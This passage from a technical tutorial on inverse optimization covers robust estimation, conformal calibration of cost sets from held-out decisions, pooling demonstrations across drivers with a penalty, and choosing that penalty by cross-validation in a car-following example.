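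For some problems, robustness changes nothing. In situation B, suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and observed gaps, and the observer uses the version of the Wasserstein distance that squares each movement. If there are no limits on the possible gaps, the worst expected loss over the ball is

(root-mean-square error on the demonstrations + ε)².

The same lower end minimises both this and the ordinary error, so it is still the plain average of the implied probabilities. A larger ε makes the observer more pessimistic about the model's accuracy but does not change the estimate.

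*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) gives another such example, with two unknown costs. The estimate from the ordinary fit also solves the robust problem, and decisions based on it can be arbitrarily bad. An observer who wants to shrink an envelope towards something familiar therefore needs an explicit reference.

### Calibrating a set on held-out decisions

Lin and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which adjusts the size of a set until it explains enough decisions that the fit has not used. Their method has four steps:

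1. Split the recorded decisions into a training part and a validation part.
2. Fit a single cost vector to the training part.
3. For each validation decision, find the cost vector closest in direction to the fitted one that would make the decision optimal, and record the angle between them.
4. Choose the smallest angle that covers at least γ(N + 1) of the N validation decisions, and include every cost vector within that angle of the fitted one.

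They prove that, with probability at least γ, this set contains a cost vector that makes the next person's decision optimal. The proof requires independent decisions from the same source, but it holds for any fitting method in step 2, because a poor fit just leads to a larger set.

Small validation samples weaken the guarantee. The highest possible γ is N/(N + 1), which would be 89% if an observer held out 8 of the 40 driving segments. This figure is also an average over many possible validation samples. Lin and colleagues give a second bound on how far the coverage of the particular set an observer obtains can be from γ. With 8 validation decisions, this bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it rules out no level of coverage. Even with 1,000, it is about 26 points.

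Actual coverage in their experiments was much closer to the target than this. They simulated 1,000 people choosing routes or packing items under a budget, each with their own perception of the costs, and used the calibrated set to recommend decisions that were good in the worst case. Compared with recommendations from a single cost estimate, these reduced the excess cost by 20 to 30% for routes and by 40 to 57% for packing. They also reduced the excess cost as the people themselves perceived it, by 13 to 23%. With only 160 decisions in total, four times as many as a minute of driving provides, the method had no benefit for routes, because there was too little data to both fit the cost vector and calibrate the set well.

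Each simulated person has one perception of the costs and acts on it without guarding against anything. The calibrated set therefore describes how much these perceptions vary and how uncertain the analyst is about the next person's, and it would not be an envelope even with enough data.

Suppose risk-neutral followers each have a single estimate of the braking probability, spread between 0.2 and 0.4. A calibrated set that covers almost all of these estimates would be close to [0.2, 0.4]. A follower whose estimate is 0.3 keeps a gap of 3.2 in both A and B. But if the observer used the calibrated set as an envelope, the model would predict a gap of 3.6 in A and 2.8 in B for every follower.

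Held-out decisions are still useful for driving if the observer uses them to calibrate the predictions instead. Suppose the observer fits an envelope and then compares its predicted gaps with nine new ones. If all the demonstrations are independent, there is at least a 90% chance that the prediction error for the next gap will be no larger than the largest of those nine errors. This margin shows a planner how wrong the predictions may be, but it doesn't correct an overfitted envelope.

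### Pooling data from several drivers

Other drivers are a natural source for a reference. Beliaev and Pedarsani model each demonstrator's reward as a shared part plus an individual deviation. If f is a list of features, person i acts on the reward

(θ + ε_i)·f,

and a separate parameter β_i describes how consistently that person chooses good actions. They estimate all of these together by maximum likelihood. When the fit updates the shared weights θ, more consistent people have more influence.

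Splitting the reward in two does not regularise anything by itself. If the observer adds some amount to θ and subtracts it from every ε_i, each person's reward stays the same, and so does the likelihood. For this reason, Beliaev and Pedarsani's result that the true θ maximises the likelihood comes with the warning that it is not the only maximiser. Free deviations also let every person have a separate best fit, just as if there were no pooling. To share information between people, the observer needs a penalty on the deviations, such as

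total loss over all drivers + λ Σ ‖δ_i‖²,

where δ_i is the difference between driver i's offsets and a common set of offsets. With λ = 0, the observer fits every driver separately, and with a very large λ, all drivers get the same envelope.

Suppose the lower ends of ten followers vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the observer has one demonstration in B from each. The best strength is again a ratio of variances, 0.1²/0.05² = 4. If the observer knew the group's average exactly, the expected squared error for one follower would fall from 0.010 to 0.002. Using the average of the other nine demonstrations instead gives an error of about 0.003. If the followers vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, even knowing the average exactly reduces the error only to 0.008.

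Pooling therefore helps most when people are alike. To estimate how alike they are, the observer has to separate differences between people from noise in their actions, since both make the implied probabilities vary. The observer can estimate the noise from repeated demonstrations by the same person and attribute the remaining variation to differences between people.

In the simulator study, regularising towards the average of all ten envelopes would pull the envelopes of drivers 2 and 5 towards each other, even though they are nearly opposite. A group of similar drivers might be a better reference for each, but assigning a driver to a group also requires data.

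Distributional IRL needs similar safeguards because it must learn more from the same demonstrations, estimating a distribution of rewards or returns instead of one value. A penalty that worked there might not suit an envelope, whose members are distributions that the demonstrator guards against.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The observer usually chooses a penalty by cross-validation. This means dividing the data into parts called folds, fitting the model to all but one of them, measuring the error on the remaining one, and repeating this for every fold and every candidate strength. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues used up to five folds and eight candidate radii. They averaged the best radius from each fold, then refitted the model to all the data. With ten decisions, each fold contained two.

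Their simulated decisions were independent, but consecutive segments of driving are not. Neighbouring segments have nearly the same gap and speed, and in the simulator study the driver's modelled plan lasted for two segments. If the observer assigns segments to folds at random, most test segments will have a neighbour in the training data. A weak penalty then looks better than it should, because fitting the noise in one segment helps to predict the next.

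Correlation also makes the data less informative than the same number of independent observations. If the errors in neighbouring segments have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further segment, the average of 40 errors is only as precise as the average of about 13 independent ones.

Holding out continuous blocks reduces the leakage. The observer could divide a minute into five blocks of 12 seconds and drop the segments on either side of the test block from the training data. But each block then contains only eight manoeuvres, and since the leader changed lanes with probability 0.1, there is a 43% chance that a block includes no lane change. The observer could learn little about the limits on lane changes from the error on such a block.

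Cross-validation on one person's data also works best when the choice of penalty matters least, as the table of pulled estimates illustrates. With one demonstration in B, the penalty has a large effect, but the observer has nothing to hold out. With sixteen, the observer could hold some out, but the expected errors differ by only about 0.0001, while the noise in a single implied probability has a variance of 0.01.

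Choosing the regularisation strength λ from other drivers' data would be better. An observer could fit the envelopes of nine drivers in the simulator study to their training drives with each candidate λ, measure the errors on their test drives, and use the best λ for the tenth driver. The segments within a drive would still be correlated, but the observer would be comparing separate drives and separate people. However, all ten drivers followed the same leader, so the chosen λ might not suit other traffic.

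Whichever method the observer uses, it is worth checking how much the predictions depend on λ. Suppose the average implied probability in B is 0.2 and the reference is 0.3. Raising λ from 0 to 4 moves the predicted gap from 2.8 to 3.12 with one demonstration, but only to 2.88 with sixteen. With one demonstration, then, the prediction depends heavily on the observer's choice of penalty, and a planner that relies on it should allow for the whole range of predicted gaps.
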